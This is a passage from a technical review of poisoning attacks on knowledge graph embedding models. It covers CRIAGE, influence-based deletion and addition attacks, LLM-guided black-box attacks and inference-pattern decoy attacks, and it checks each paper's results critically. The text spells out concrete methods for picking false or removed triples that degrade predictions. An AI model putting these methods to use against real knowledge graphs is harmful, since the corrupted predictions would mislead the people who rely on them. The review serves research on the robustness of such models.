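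CRIAGE trains an inverter network to turn z′ back into a triple. The inverter is the second half of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it to another form. The first half is the embedding model, which stays fixed and converts a subject and relation into z. The inverter learns to recover the subject and relation from z. For DistMult, it passes z through one linear layer and then feeds the result to two more, one that picks an entity and one that picks a relation. For ConvE, a layer that reverses the convolution comes first.

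On WordNet, the inverter recovered both names for 89.5 per cent of the test pairs with DistMult and 94.2 per cent with ConvE. On YAGO3-10, it recovered both for 96.4 per cent with DistMult and 98.0 per cent with ConvE. A standard search for the pair with the largest dot product would also have worked for DistMult, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues wanted a procedure that suited several models.

These accuracies don't show that the inverter picks the most damaging pair available, which is what the attack needs. Each test vector came from a real pair and so had a correct answer, whereas the free search usually produces a vector that matches no pair. The experiments never compared the inverter's choice with the best of the 4.5 million candidates.

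### Checking the estimates by retraining

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the formula on Nations and Kinship, which are small enough for repeated retraining. For each of ten random targets, they removed each neighbouring triple in turn, retrained the model, and recorded the true change in the target's score. For additions, they tried 200 random triples with the same object as the target. They checked whether CRIAGE ranked the candidates in the same order as retraining did.

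They also compared CRIAGE with influence functions, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, had adapted to machine learning. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted for slightly more:

influence of x′ on x = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x′)

Here x′ is the training example, x is the test example, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on each. Removing one of n training examples amounts to reducing its weight by 1/n, so multiplying the influence by −1/n estimates the effect of removal. H covers all the model's parameters, but CRIAGE's version covers only the object's vector. CRIAGE also predicts the target's score instead of its loss.

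The table shows Spearman's rank correlation with the true order, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. All vectors had length 10.

| Method | Nations, additions | Nations, removals | Kinship, additions | Kinship, removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's own score | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Influence function without H | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| CRIAGE | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
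| Influence function | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

CRIAGE came close to the full influence function, so following only the object's vector lost little accuracy here, and the errors in the removal formula can't have mattered much either. Leaving out H did far more harm, especially on Nations. The correlations in the top row don't support the idea that the facts a model is surest of matter most to its other predictions. Zhang and colleagues had used the same idea to justify their deletion score. In CRIAGE's formula, a triple that the model is sure of has a small 1 − p and so has little influence.

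A stricter measure, Kendall's τ, separates the methods more clearly. CRIAGE scored 0.84 and 0.85 on Nations, so it ordered about 92 per cent of candidate pairs correctly. The influence function scored 0.95 and 0.96. An attacker uses only the top candidate, and neither measure shows how often CRIAGE found the right one.

The conditions also suited the straight-line approximation. Nations has about 114 training triples per entity and Kinship about 39, compared with 3.5 in WN18 and 8.8 in YAGO3-10. With that many triples and vectors of length 10, a single triple usually has low leverage and the approximation works well. Both are less likely with longer vectors and sparser graphs, where Pezeshkpour and colleagues couldn't check the estimates.

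CRIAGE's advantage over influence functions is that it needs less time and memory. For YAGO3-10 with vectors of length 200, the full model has about 25 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 600 trillion entries, while CRIAGE's has 40,000. In tests on parts of Kinship, the influence function's running time rose with the square of the number of entities, while CRIAGE's hardly changed. Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran out of memory when they used influence functions with vectors longer than 10. But Koh and Liang had already described ways to calculate influence without building the full Hessian, so the real difference may be smaller.

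### How much damage the additions did

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the attacks on WN18 and YAGO3-10, with 5,000 test triples each, adding one false triple per target. They compared CRIAGE-Add with random false triples and with an "opposite" attack, which gives −z to the inverter. The opposite attack moves the object away from the target without estimating the resistance, so comparing it with CRIAGE-Add shows what the rest of the method contributes.

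They also tried two variants. CRIAGE-FT leaves the target alone and raises the score of its closest false competitor (a decoy). For each target, CRIAGE-Best uses whichever of the CRIAGE-Add and CRIAGE-FT edits has the larger estimated effect. The table gives Hits@1 as a percentage over all test triples.

| Edit | YAGO3-10, DistMult | YAGO3-10, ConvE | WN18, DistMult | WN18, ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
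| None | 37.0 | 41.2 | 93.1 | 93.3 |
| Random | 34.9 | 38.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| Opposite | 33.2 | 38.0 | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| CRIAGE-Add | 29.1 | 36.9 | 86.4 | 87.8 |
| CRIAGE-FT | 27.7 | 33.2 | 79.2 | 80.0 |
| CRIAGE-Best | 26.9 | 31.9 | 77.9 | 79.1 |

The paper's introduction reports much larger drops in Hits@1, of up to 50.7 points on YAGO3-10 and 27.3 points on WN18. They come from a separate test on 100 "uncertain" triples per graph, chosen because the model ranked them first by the smallest margins, so Hits@1 starts at 100.

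| Edit | YAGO3-10, DistMult | YAGO3-10, ConvE | WN18, DistMult | WN18, ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.6 | 83.0 | 90.4 | 89.7 |
| Opposite | 84.1 | 81.9 | 91.0 | 88.1 |
| CRIAGE-Add | 58.0 | 61.5 | 81.2 | 87.6 |
| CRIAGE-FT | 50.5 | 57.4 | 74.5 | 79.5 |
| CRIAGE-Best | 49.3 | 54.8 | 72.7 | 78.4 |

Both headline figures are for CRIAGE-Best against DistMult on the uncertain triples. Over all test triples, the same attack lowered DistMult's score by 10.1 points on YAGO3-10 and 15.2 on WN18, while random additions lowered it by about 2 points on each. On the uncertain triples, random additions lowered the score by 12.4 and 9.6 points, which is roughly a quarter of the headline drop on YAGO3-10 and a third of the one on WN18. The remaining drop is still large for one triple per target, but it applies to the predictions that were easiest to overturn.

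The figures are presumably averages over several runs, because a value such as 87.6 can't come from a single ranking of 100 triples, even if each triple supplies two queries. The paper reports no error bars, so it is unknown how much those runs varied.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude that the models are more robust on YAGO3-10 than on WN18. This is true of the points lost to CRIAGE-Best over all test triples, but CRIAGE-Add lowered DistMult's score slightly more on YAGO3-10 (7.9 points) than on WN18 (6.7). As a share of its starting score, DistMult also lost more to CRIAGE-Best on YAGO3-10 (27 per cent) than on WN18 (16 per cent). Scores for uncertain triples also fell far more on YAGO3-10. The comparison between models is more consistent. In every test, ConvE lost more than DistMult to random additions and less to CRIAGE-Best.

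The gap between CRIAGE-Add and the opposite attack varies a lot. For the uncertain triples on YAGO3-10, CRIAGE-Add lowered Hits@1 by 26 points more than the opposite attack with DistMult and by 20 points more with ConvE. For ConvE on WN18, the difference was half a point, so the Hessian and the search added almost nothing there.

CRIAGE-FT lowered Hits@1 more than CRIAGE-Add in every column. Pezeshkpour and colleagues explain that the graph contains no evidence for a false triple, so its score is easier to change. The score also needs to rise only slightly, since the false triple is already the target's closest competitor. But raising one competitor's score may lower the target by only one rank, whereas lowering the target's own score can move several competitors above it. This may be why CRIAGE-Add lowered DistMult's mean reciprocal rank over all of YAGO3-10's test triples slightly more,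 to 0.379, compared with 0.387 for CRIAGE-FT.

The damage also depended on the relation. For DistMult on YAGO3-10, CRIAGE-Add lowered Hits@1 by 7.2 points for "plays for" but only 0.7 points for "is connected to", which mostly links airports. ConvE lost 5.8 and 4.6 points on the same two relations. Flights usually go both ways, so the training data may well contain the target's mirrored triple. Because DistMult is symmetric, training on that triple protects the target. ConvE isn't symmetric, which would fit its larger loss on "is connected to".

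### Changing what kind of thing the object is

Pezeshkpour and colleagues list eight of the top additions, four for each model. In most of these triples, the object is treated as the wrong type of entity. The last example below is from ConvE, and the others are from DistMult.

| Target | Added triple |
|---|---|
| Brisbane Airport, is connected to, Boulia Airport | Osman Özköylü, is politician of, Boulia Airport |
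| Jalna District, is located in, India | United States, has won prize, India |
| Quincy Promes, was born in, Amsterdam | Gmina Krzeszyce, has gender, Amsterdam |
| Robert Louis, influences, David Leavitt | David Louhoungou, has gender, David Leavitt |

The added triples treat an airport as a place with politicians, India as a prize, and a city and a writer as genders. Such triples score well under the formula because the most damaging z′ points away from the target's z, and a relation that takes a different type of object is likely to produce such a vector. The model also gives these triples a low probability, so they have almost their full effect.

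A false but believable triple, such as a wrong birthplace for Quincy Promes, would affect an object that is already a city and has many similar triples. CRIAGE doesn't check whether an edit is believable, and someone reading the table would notice the edits at once. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the additions are "mostly" attempts to change the object's type, but they don't give a count.

### Limits of the method

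CRIAGE searches only facts that share the target's object, which rules out the inverse triples that often provide the best evidence in WN18. The restriction also affects how the estimated change in the target's score relates to its rank. When a query hides the object, the other candidates' vectors barely change, so a lower score for the target usually lowers its rank. When the query hides the subject, every candidate triple contains the object whose vector the attack moved, so all the scores change and the target may keep its rank.

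In an appendix, Pezeshkpour and colleagues derive estimates for TransE and for edits that share the target's subject or both of its entities, but they leave the experiments to future work. They tested CRIAGE only on DistMult and ConvE, both multiplicative models. CRIAGE did poorly in a later comparison by Bhardwaj and colleagues.

They also never measured CRIAGE-Remove as an attack. Apart from the retraining test, they used it to extract rules that explain predictions and to find errors in the graph. A removal attack might have worked well on YAGO3-10, where many triples have a near duplicate. Pezeshkpour found that for 75 per cent of the "is affiliated to" triples, the graph also contains a "plays for" triple with the same two entities. Such a duplicate shares the target's object, so CRIAGE-Remove could select it for removal.

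Finally, the estimate is local, meaning that it describes a small change to a finished model. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that the derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached a true minimum. Embedding models rarely reach one exactly. Koh and Liang found that influence functions remained useful for a neural network that hadn't reached one, but they measured the true effect of a removal by continuing training from the existing parameters. A model retrained from random vectors can settle into a different solution, and CRIAGE's formula doesn't account for this. The formula also considers one edit at a time, although an attack on 5,000 targets in WN18 adds a false triple for every 28 real ones, and several of those can change the same object's vector.

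## How do similarity, gradients and language models pick influential facts?

CRIAGE's formula works only for multiplicative models and accounts only for changes to the vector of the target's object. Bhardwaj and colleagues wanted attacks that work on any embedding model, so they based their instance-attribution attacks on general methods for tracing a prediction back to the training examples behind it. The attacker scores the influence of each triple in the target's neighbourhood and deletes the highest-scoring one. To add a triple, the attacker inserts an altered copy of that one.

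### Three kinds of influence score

The scores that need the least computation measure how similar the model's representations of two triples are. An embedding model combines the vectors of a triple and then reduces the result to one number. Without that last step, the result is a vector, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call the triple's feature vector. DistMult's feature vector is the coordinate-by-coordinate product of the subject, relation and object vectors, and TransE's is −(s + r − o).

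Suppose a DistMult target has s = (1, 2), r = (2, 1) and o = (1, 0.5). Its feature vector is (2, 1), and its score is the sum of the coordinates, 3. The attacker can compare this vector with a neighbour's by taking their dot product, the distance between them, or their cosine, which is the dot product divided by both lengths:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

If the neighbour's feature vector is (2, 1.5), the dot product is 5.5 and the lengths are 2.24 and 2.5, so the cosine is 0.98. Two vectors with the same direction have a cosine of 1. The table adds another neighbour with a longer vector.

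| Neighbour's feature vector | Dot product | Distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.5) | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| (6, −1) | 11 | 4.5 | 0.81 |

Distance and cosine tend to pick neighbours that resemble the target, while the dot product tends to pick those with long vectors. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the dot product's poor results to this bias. With DistMult on WN18RR, deletions chosen by dot product lowered the targets' MRR from 1.00 to 0.89, and those chosen by cosine lowered it to 0.25.

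The attacker can also compare gradients. The gradient of the loss on a triple shows how much training on that triple would change each of the model's parameters. If two triples change the same parameters in the same direction, training on one also improves the fit of the other. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared gradients by dot product, distance and cosine too. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) had tested such scores against three minimal requirements for explaining a prediction by similar examples, and the cosine of the gradients did best.

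Influence functions put the inverse Hessian between the two gradients, to account for how strongly the rest of the data resists each push. Bhardwaj and colleagues followed Koh and Liang in avoiding the full Hessian, which would be far too large to build. For each target they estimated the product H⁻¹g, where g is the target's gradient, and reused this one vector for every neighbour. The estimate adds up the terms of a series,

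H⁻¹g = g + (I − H)g + (I − H)²g + …

and approximates H from random samples of the training triples. The series can settle only if the loss curves upward in every direction, which isn't guaranteed for a whole embedding model. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore added a damping term, a constant on the Hessian's diagonal that is large enough to make all the curvature positive.

Even with these shortcuts, influence functions needed as much computation for each target as one training pass over the graph. For 100 targets in WN18RR, they took 79 minutes, while the gradient scores took 7 to 9 seconds and the cosine of feature vectors took 0.07 seconds. In FB15k-237, where targets have more neighbours, the gradient scores took about two minutes and the cosine of feature vectors took 0.15 seconds.

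### What one deletion did

The table shows the targets' MRR, initially 1.00, after one deletion per target. Each test had 100 targets except the one for TransE on WN18RR, where the model ranked only 15 test triples first. CRIAGE doesn't apply to ComplEx or TransE in this comparison.

| Graph and model | Random neighbour | Zhang and colleagues | CRIAGE | Feature cosine | Gradient cosine | Influence function |
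|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.85 | 0.86 | – | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.82 | 0.71 | failed | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.82 | 0.54 | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.65 | 0.62 | – | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
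| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.62 | 0.57 | failed | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.71 | 0.62 | – | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

On WN18RR, the new attacks did far more damage than the older ones to all three multiplicative models. The 2019 attack did slightly more damage to TransE, but 15 targets give only 30 queries, so one query falling from first place to the bottom of the list lowers MRR by 0.03.

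On FB15k-237, deletions chosen with the best of the seven scores lowered MRR by only 0.08 to 0.10 more than random deletions did. They lowered it by 0.03 to 0.06 more than the 2019 attack on the multiplicative models, but by 0.01 less on TransE. These comparisons slightly overstate the new attacks' advantage because the best of the seven was picked after seeing the results. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that a prediction in FB15k-237 depends on a group of triples, so deleting one does little harm.

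CRIAGE failed on ConvE because the Hessian it needs could not be inverted, although Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found it invertible in practice. CRIAGE also assumes a different loss function from the one in these experiments, so Bhardwaj and colleagues retrained DistMult with the loss CRIAGE assumes. CRIAGE still lowered MRR less than the cosine similarity of feature vectors did. On WN18RR, MRR fell to 0.67 with CRIAGE and to 0.12 with cosine similarity.

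The abstract gives an improvement of "up to 62%" over the baselines, but the paper doesn't show how this was calculated. One result that matches is DistMult on WN18RR, where the best deletion lowered MRR by 75 per cent and deleting a random neighbour lowered it by 13 per cent, a difference of 62 percentage points. But the same subtraction gives 65 points for ConvE, so the match may be a coincidence. Against each model's strongest baseline, the largest gain is 57 points, for ComplEx on WN18RR.

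### Why the cheap scores did as well

This result is surprising because the influence function was much less accurate without the Hessian in CRIAGE's retraining tests. But the attacker needs only the top-ranked triple, not the full ranking, and in WN18RR that triple is often obvious.

One target is (feverish, derivationally related form, pyrexia), where pyrexia is the medical word for fever. The training data also contains the mirrored triple, (pyrexia, derivationally related form, feverish). DistMult gives the two triples identical feature vectors, so their cosine similarity is 1 and their distance is 0, and no other neighbour can be closer. Their losses, and therefore their gradients, are also identical. Any sensible score will rank the mirrored triple at or near the top.

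Many of the targets probably had such a mirrored triple. Dettmers and colleagues' program for looking up mirrored facts reached an MRR of 0.35 on WN18RR, which suggests that roughly a third of the test triples have a mirrored triple. Bhardwaj and colleagues drew their targets from the 38 per cent of test triples that DistMult ranked first.

ConvE fits this explanation. Its network processes the subject and relation together, so there is no reason to expect mirrored triples to share a feature vector, and the cosine of feature vectors did no better than a random choice. Bhardwaj and colleagues also attribute the failure to ConvE's deeper network. The gradients of mirrored triples still involve the same two entities and relation, and the gradient scores worked very well.

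Damping probably also narrowed the gap between gradients and influence functions. If the damping constant is large compared with the curvature, the damped Hessian is almost a multiple of the identity matrix, and the influence function ranks triples in nearly the same order as the dot product of their gradients. In all eight tests, the MRRs after deletions chosen by the two scores were within 0.03 of each other. The paper doesn't report the damping values, so it is unclear how much curvature information the damped Hessian kept.

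The TransE results need a different explanation, because most of the model's 15 targets had hierarchical relations such as "has part". On these targets, choosing facts by the cosine of feature vectors lowered MRR to 0.56, while choosing them by the influence function lowered it only to 0.71. With only 15 targets, this is weak evidence that the cosine score, which takes less computation, is better.

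### Turning a deletion into an addition

To choose an addition, the attacker takes the most influential triple, keeps its relation and the entity it shares with the target, and replaces the other entity with the one least similar to it in the graph. The attacker measures similarity by the cosine between entity vectors for multiplicative models and by the distance between them for TransE. If the target is (Mira, speaks, Italian) and the most influential triple is (Mira, lives in, Lugano), the attacker adds (Mira, lives in, X), where X is the entity least like Lugano. This takes one comparison per entity, whereas a full search would also have to try every relation.

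Bhardwaj and colleagues expect the false triple to reduce the influence of the true one, and the algebra of DistMult partly supports this. Training on (Mira, lives in, Lugano) pulls Mira's vector towards the product of the vectors for "lives in" and Lugano. If X points in roughly the opposite direction to Lugano, training on the false triple pulls Mira's vector the other way. But as with the 2019 additions, training on the true triple still pulls it back, and the model can fit the false triple by moving X instead.

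The results on WN18RR suggest that the additions worked in another way. The table shows the targets after additions chosen by gradient distance, which was the most damaging of the new scores for the three multiplicative models.

| Model | MRR, random neighbour | MRR, best 2019 attack | MRR, gradient distance | Hits@1, gradient distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
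| ComplEx | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| ConvE | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| TransE | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

When a query falls from rank 1 to rank 2, MRR drops half as much as Hits@1. For DistMult, Hits@1 fell by 0.21 and MRR by 0.11, and the ratio is almost the same for ComplEx and ConvE, so nearly every target that lost first place fell only to second. But after the deletions chosen by feature cosine, the DistMult targets that lost first place had an average reciprocal rank of about 0.11, which corresponds to rank 9.

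A single new competitor would produce this pattern. Suppose the influential triple is (pyrexia, derivationally related form, feverish) and the attacker replaces "pyrexia" with "harbour". DistMult gives (harbour, derivationally related form, feverish) the same score as (feverish, derivationally related form, harbour), so training on the false triple makes "harbour" a strong competitor to "pyrexia" for the query (feverish, derivationally related form, ?). The filter doesn't remove "harbour", because the graph contains the false triple only in the other direction. The same can happen with ComplEx, which scores a symmetric relation almost equally in both directions, and with ConvE, because Bhardwaj and colleagues trained it to predict subjects and objects with the same relation vector.

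If this is right, the evidence for the target may have barely weakened, and the replacement entity may not need to be dissimilar. Replacing the entity in the same influential triple with a random one would test this, but the paper doesn't make that comparison. Its random baseline adds an unrelated triple in the neighbourhood, which changes the relation as well as the entity.

The attack failed on TransE, where random additions did more damage than additions chosen by any of the seven scores. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the influential triples there usually had the same hierarchical relation as the target. If (body, has part, arm) supports (arm, has part, hand), a false triple in which something else has an arm as a part still leaves "arm" in the middle of a hierarchy and creates no competitor for "hand". On FB15k-237, where few facts have a mirrored counterpart, the best additions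 lowered MRR by only 0.02 to 0.04 more than the more damaging kind of random addition did, a difference that could be noise.

### Choosing facts by their text

All these scores depend on the trained model's vectors. A black-box attacker doesn't have them, so it works from the graph alone, including the names and descriptions of its entities. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this text to choose triples in *Exploiting Pre-Trained Language Models for Black-Box Attack against Knowledge Graph Embeddings*. According to *Mind The Margins* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a language model encodes each triple as a vector, and the attacker uses these vectors to pick an influential neighbour to delete or add. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model on random walks, which are sequences of entities and relations along the graph's links, so that the vectors would reflect the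 graph's structure as well as its wording.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAtKGE*, instead asked a large language model, Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters), to choose the triple and give a reason. The prompt presents the task as a multiple-choice question and contains an instruction, a worked example, the candidate triples and, optionally, descriptions of the entities.

A target in FB15k-237 can have too many neighbours to fit in the prompt, and with long lists Qwen's reasoning switched back and forth between options. Li and colleagues therefore shortened the list first. For deletions, they encoded the target and its neighbours with another language model, Llama3-8B, and kept the neighbours with the highest cosine similarity to the target. Keeping 10 worked best on FB15k-237. Keeping only 5 left DistMult's MRR at 0.70, slightly worse for the attacker than the 0.66 from random deletions.

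Text alone can mislead such a filter. Li and colleagues found that the entity closest to "20th United States Congress" was "21st United States Congress" rather than any member of the 20th. To correct for this, they fine-tuned Llama to tell true triples from false ones while giving it a summary of the graph several links away from each entity.

For additions, the attacker again replaces one entity in an influential triple, but Qwen chooses the replacement from a list of candidates. The candidates are within three links of the target's entities but not directly linked to them. The list combines the 30 highest-ranked entities on each of three centrality measures. PageRank is high for entities that a random walker would visit often, betweenness for those on many shortest paths, and closeness for those a short distance from the rest. Without duplicates, the combined lists averaged 46 entities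 on WN18RR and 58 on FB15k-237.

The next table shows MRR after one deletion per target. The rule-based attack, from *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2022), learns logical rules from the graph and deletes a triple that the most confident rule relies on.

| Graph and model | Random | Influence function | Rules | Yang and colleagues | LLMAtKGE |
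|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
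| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

LLMAtKGE did best on WN18RR against the three multiplicative models. On FB15k-237, it barely differed from random deletion against DistMult. Its additions beat the rule-based ones on WN18RR only for ConvE, by 0.01. Across deletions and additions, it produced the lowest MRR of the black-box attacks in 8 of 16 tests and tied for lowest in one.

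Some of its lead is doubtful. The influence-function baseline left ConvE at 0.86 on WN18RR, no better than random, although Bhardwaj and colleagues had reached 0.22 with influence functions. Li and colleagues may have mislabelled the baseline, because its figures for ConvE and TransE look more like the 0.87 and 0.56 that Bhardwaj and colleagues got from the cosine of feature vectors. The two studies also used different targets. Li and colleagues say they used only test triples that all four models ranked first, but they don't say how many there were. There may be few on WN18RR, because TransE ranked few test triples first there in the earlier experiments.

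The choice of prompt also favoured LLMAtKGE. Li and colleagues tested the WN18RR deletions with and without the worked example and the entity descriptions. The main results for DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE match those from the prompt with only the example, while the TransE result matches the one from the prompt with both. They apparently reported the better prompt for each model, which a black-box attacker could not have known in advance. The effect is small for the multiplicative models, where including both parts would have raised MRR by 0.01 or 0.02.

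### Are the stated reasons tested?

For the target (feverish, derivationally related form, pyrexia), Qwen selected the mirrored triple for deletion. Its output explained that the two facts reinforce each other, so removing one should make the link prediction model less confident in the other. This explanation is probably correct and agrees with the algebra of DistMult.

But the prompt had already supplied that reason. Its worked example recommends deleting (call, verb group, telephone) because it is the inverse of the target, (telephone, verb group, call), and adds that ConvE and similar models rely heavily on such evidence. In the prompt as printed, the explanation supports option 1 but the answer field contains 3. Even without the example or the descriptions, deletions lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.24, compared with 0.21 with the example, so Qwen could choose well without the hint. The published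 cases include none from that version, so it is unclear how Qwen would have justified those choices.

Another published case shows how much the worked example can shape the reasoning. Qwen had to choose a deletion for (throbbing, derivationally related form, throb), and one option was identical to the target. Its output switched repeatedly between that option and the mirrored triple, and kept returning to the worked example to guess what the user wanted. Li and colleagues treat this as hesitation, which their filters are meant to reduce.

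Some of the reasons are also wrong. In the "feverish" case, Qwen rejected (pyrexia, hypernym, symptom) partly because it took the triple to mean that pyrexia is the broader term. In WordNet data, the triple means that pyrexia is a kind of symptom, which is correct. The mistake did no harm, because the mirrored triple was the better choice anyway.

The reason for the addition is harder to defend. Qwen replaced "pyrexia" with "unfitness" in the mirrored triple, and the stated reason was that the embedding model might now predict "unfit" instead of "feverish". An embedding model such as DistMult has no access to the spelling or meaning of words, so the word "unfitness" can't lead it to predict "unfit". The added triple would more plausibly make "unfitness" a competing answer to the query about "feverish". LLMAtKGE's additions against DistMult on WN18RR lowered Hits@1 by 0.16 and MRR by 0.08,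 again the two-to-one ratio that results when targets fall from first place to second.

Li and colleagues offer these explanations as case studies and don't test them. The fall in MRR shows that Qwen often chose a damaging triple, but it would be just as large if every stated reason were false. They could have deleted the triples Qwen rejected one at a time and retrained, to see whether each mattered as little as its explanations imply. They could also have compared Qwen with a simple program that deletes the mirrored triple whenever there is one and otherwise deletes the filter's first choice. In the "feverish" case, the fine-tuned filter had already ranked the mirrored triple first, so Qwen's answer didn't change which triple was deleted.

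## How can logical patterns between relations be used to mislead a model?

Several of the additions described so far were meant to weaken the evidence for the target, but they probably worked by creating a new competitor for it. In their work on inference patterns, Bhardwaj and colleagues set out to create such a competitor. Their attacker picks a decoy triple, a false rival of the target, and adds facts from which the model should infer it. Adding the decoy itself would be useless, because the filter would then remove it from the ranking.

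### Three rules

An inference pattern is a rule that says if certain facts hold (the body), another fact follows (the head). *Adversarial Robustness of Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Bhardwaj, 2022) illustrates the attack with a graph for detecting money laundering. The target is (Karl, works with, Joe), and the decoy is (Karl, works with, Alice).

| Pattern | Rule | Facts that promote the decoy |
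|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | (x, r, y) ⇒ (y, r, x) | (Alice, works with, Karl) |
| Inversion | (x, r′, y) ⇒ (y, r, x) | (Alice, has employee, Karl) |
| Composition | (x, r₁, z) and (z, r₂, y) ⇒ (x, r, y) | (Karl, deposits, clean account) and (clean account, owned by, Alice) |

In each case, the decoy is the head of the rule, and the attacker adds the body. This decoy competes with Joe when the query hides the object. When the query hides the subject, the attacker needs a second decoy, in which someone else works with Joe. Symmetry and inversion therefore require two additions per target, and composition requires four.

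### Finding the relations

For symmetry, the attacker reuses the target's own relation. For inversion and composition, the attacker has to find suitable relations in the trained vectors.

In TransE, a relation is a displacement, so the inverse of r should be −r, and r₁ and r₂ compose to r if r₁ + r₂ is close to r. For the multiplicative models, Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that multiplying the subject by the relation, coordinate by coordinate, gives roughly the object. If (s, r, o) and (o, r′, s) both hold, r and r′ should therefore multiply to about 1 in every coordinate. For example, the inverse of (2, 0.5) should be (0.5, 2). If r₁ and r₂ compose to r, their product should be close to r.

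This reasoning suits TransE better than DistMult. DistMult ignores the order of subject and object, so it can fit a relation and its inverse with the same vector, even one like (2, 0.5) that is not its own reciprocal. The printed selection rule is also a problem because it picks the relation whose dot product with r is closest to 1. If 200 coordinates each multiply to 1, the dot product is 200, so a program that followed the formula literally could pass over a perfect inverse.

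Composition has an even weaker basis in these models. *A Comprehensive Study on Knowledge Graph Embedding over Relational Patterns* (2023) points out that DistMult and ComplEx don't support composition themselves, so the study too has to use a product of relations to represent it.

Some of the chosen relations are plainly wrong. In FB15k-237, the attack on ComplEx treated a person's gender as a composition of "film in which someone performed" and "town in a mailing address". It also chose a relation that links places to places as the inverse of the relation from an ethnic group to its members. Another example in Bhardwaj's thesis uses this chosen relation to link Pompano Beach to itself, although Bhardwaj calls the pair's domains and ranges loosely inverse.

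This approach makes the search much smaller because the attacker compares the relations once for the whole graph and then only has to choose entities for each target. For DistMult's 3,342 targets in FB15k-237, fixing the relation reduces the number of combinations to try from about 11.5 billion to about 48 million. On WN18, choosing the symmetry additions for all targets took 20 to 35 seconds, depending on the model and on how the attacker chose decoys, compared with 82 to 667 seconds for the attack by Zhang and colleagues.

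### Choosing the decoy

Bhardwaj and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the decoy. One is to find a case in which the model violates the rule by scoring the body as plausible but not the head. Adding the body to the graph should then lead the model to score the head as plausible too.

To measure the violation, the attacker converts each triple's score x into a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). In fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be partly true, "a implies b" means "not a, or b". Its soft truth score is

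soft truth = ab − a + 1 = 1 − a(1 − b)

where a is the value of the body and b the value of the head. For symmetry, the body is (o′, r, s) and the head is the decoy (s, r, o′). Suppose there are two candidates:

| Candidate | Body | Head | Soft truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 |
| Bob | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76 |

The attacker uses Alice for the decoy because her case has the lowest score. The model already rates it likely that Alice works with Karl, but not that Karl works with Alice. Bob's case hardly violates the rule, because the model rates both directions as unlikely.

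DistMult can never produce Alice's row because it gives a triple and its mirror image the same score. This means a and b are always equal, so the soft truth score is 1 − a(1 − a), which never falls below 0.75. The minimum is at a = 0.5, so for DistMult this method picks the candidate the model is least certain about. That candidate may still be a good decoy, but not because the model violates symmetry.

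Another method picks the candidate that the model ranks just below the target, since a small change in score should be enough to swap them. The remaining method picks the entity whose vector has the greatest cosine distance from the correct answer's. Bhardwaj and colleagues reason that such an entity is unlikely to occur near the target in the graph, so connecting it should work against the target.

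### Choosing the connecting entity

A composition also needs a middle entity, such as the clean account, so its body consists of two facts, and the body's value is the product of theirs. To choose a decoy without trying every pair of entities, the attacker groups the possible middle entities into clusters, finds the best decoy for each cluster and keeps the best overall. The attacker then picks the middle entity that gives the highest soft truth score with that decoy. Bhardwaj and colleagues justify this choice by saying that such an entity satisfies the pattern.

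But an implication with a false body also counts as true. Suppose the decoy has a value of 0.2. If the model gives both connecting facts 0.9, the soft truth score is 1 − 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.35. If it gives both 0.1, the score is 0.99. The attacker therefore chooses the account that the model rates least likely to connect Karl to Alice. This choice isn't necessarily bad, because a surprising fact may change the vectors more during training, as in CRIAGE's formula. But choosing this way doesn't find entities that fit the pattern, which may be one reason the composition attacks did poorly.

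### The comparison on two graphs

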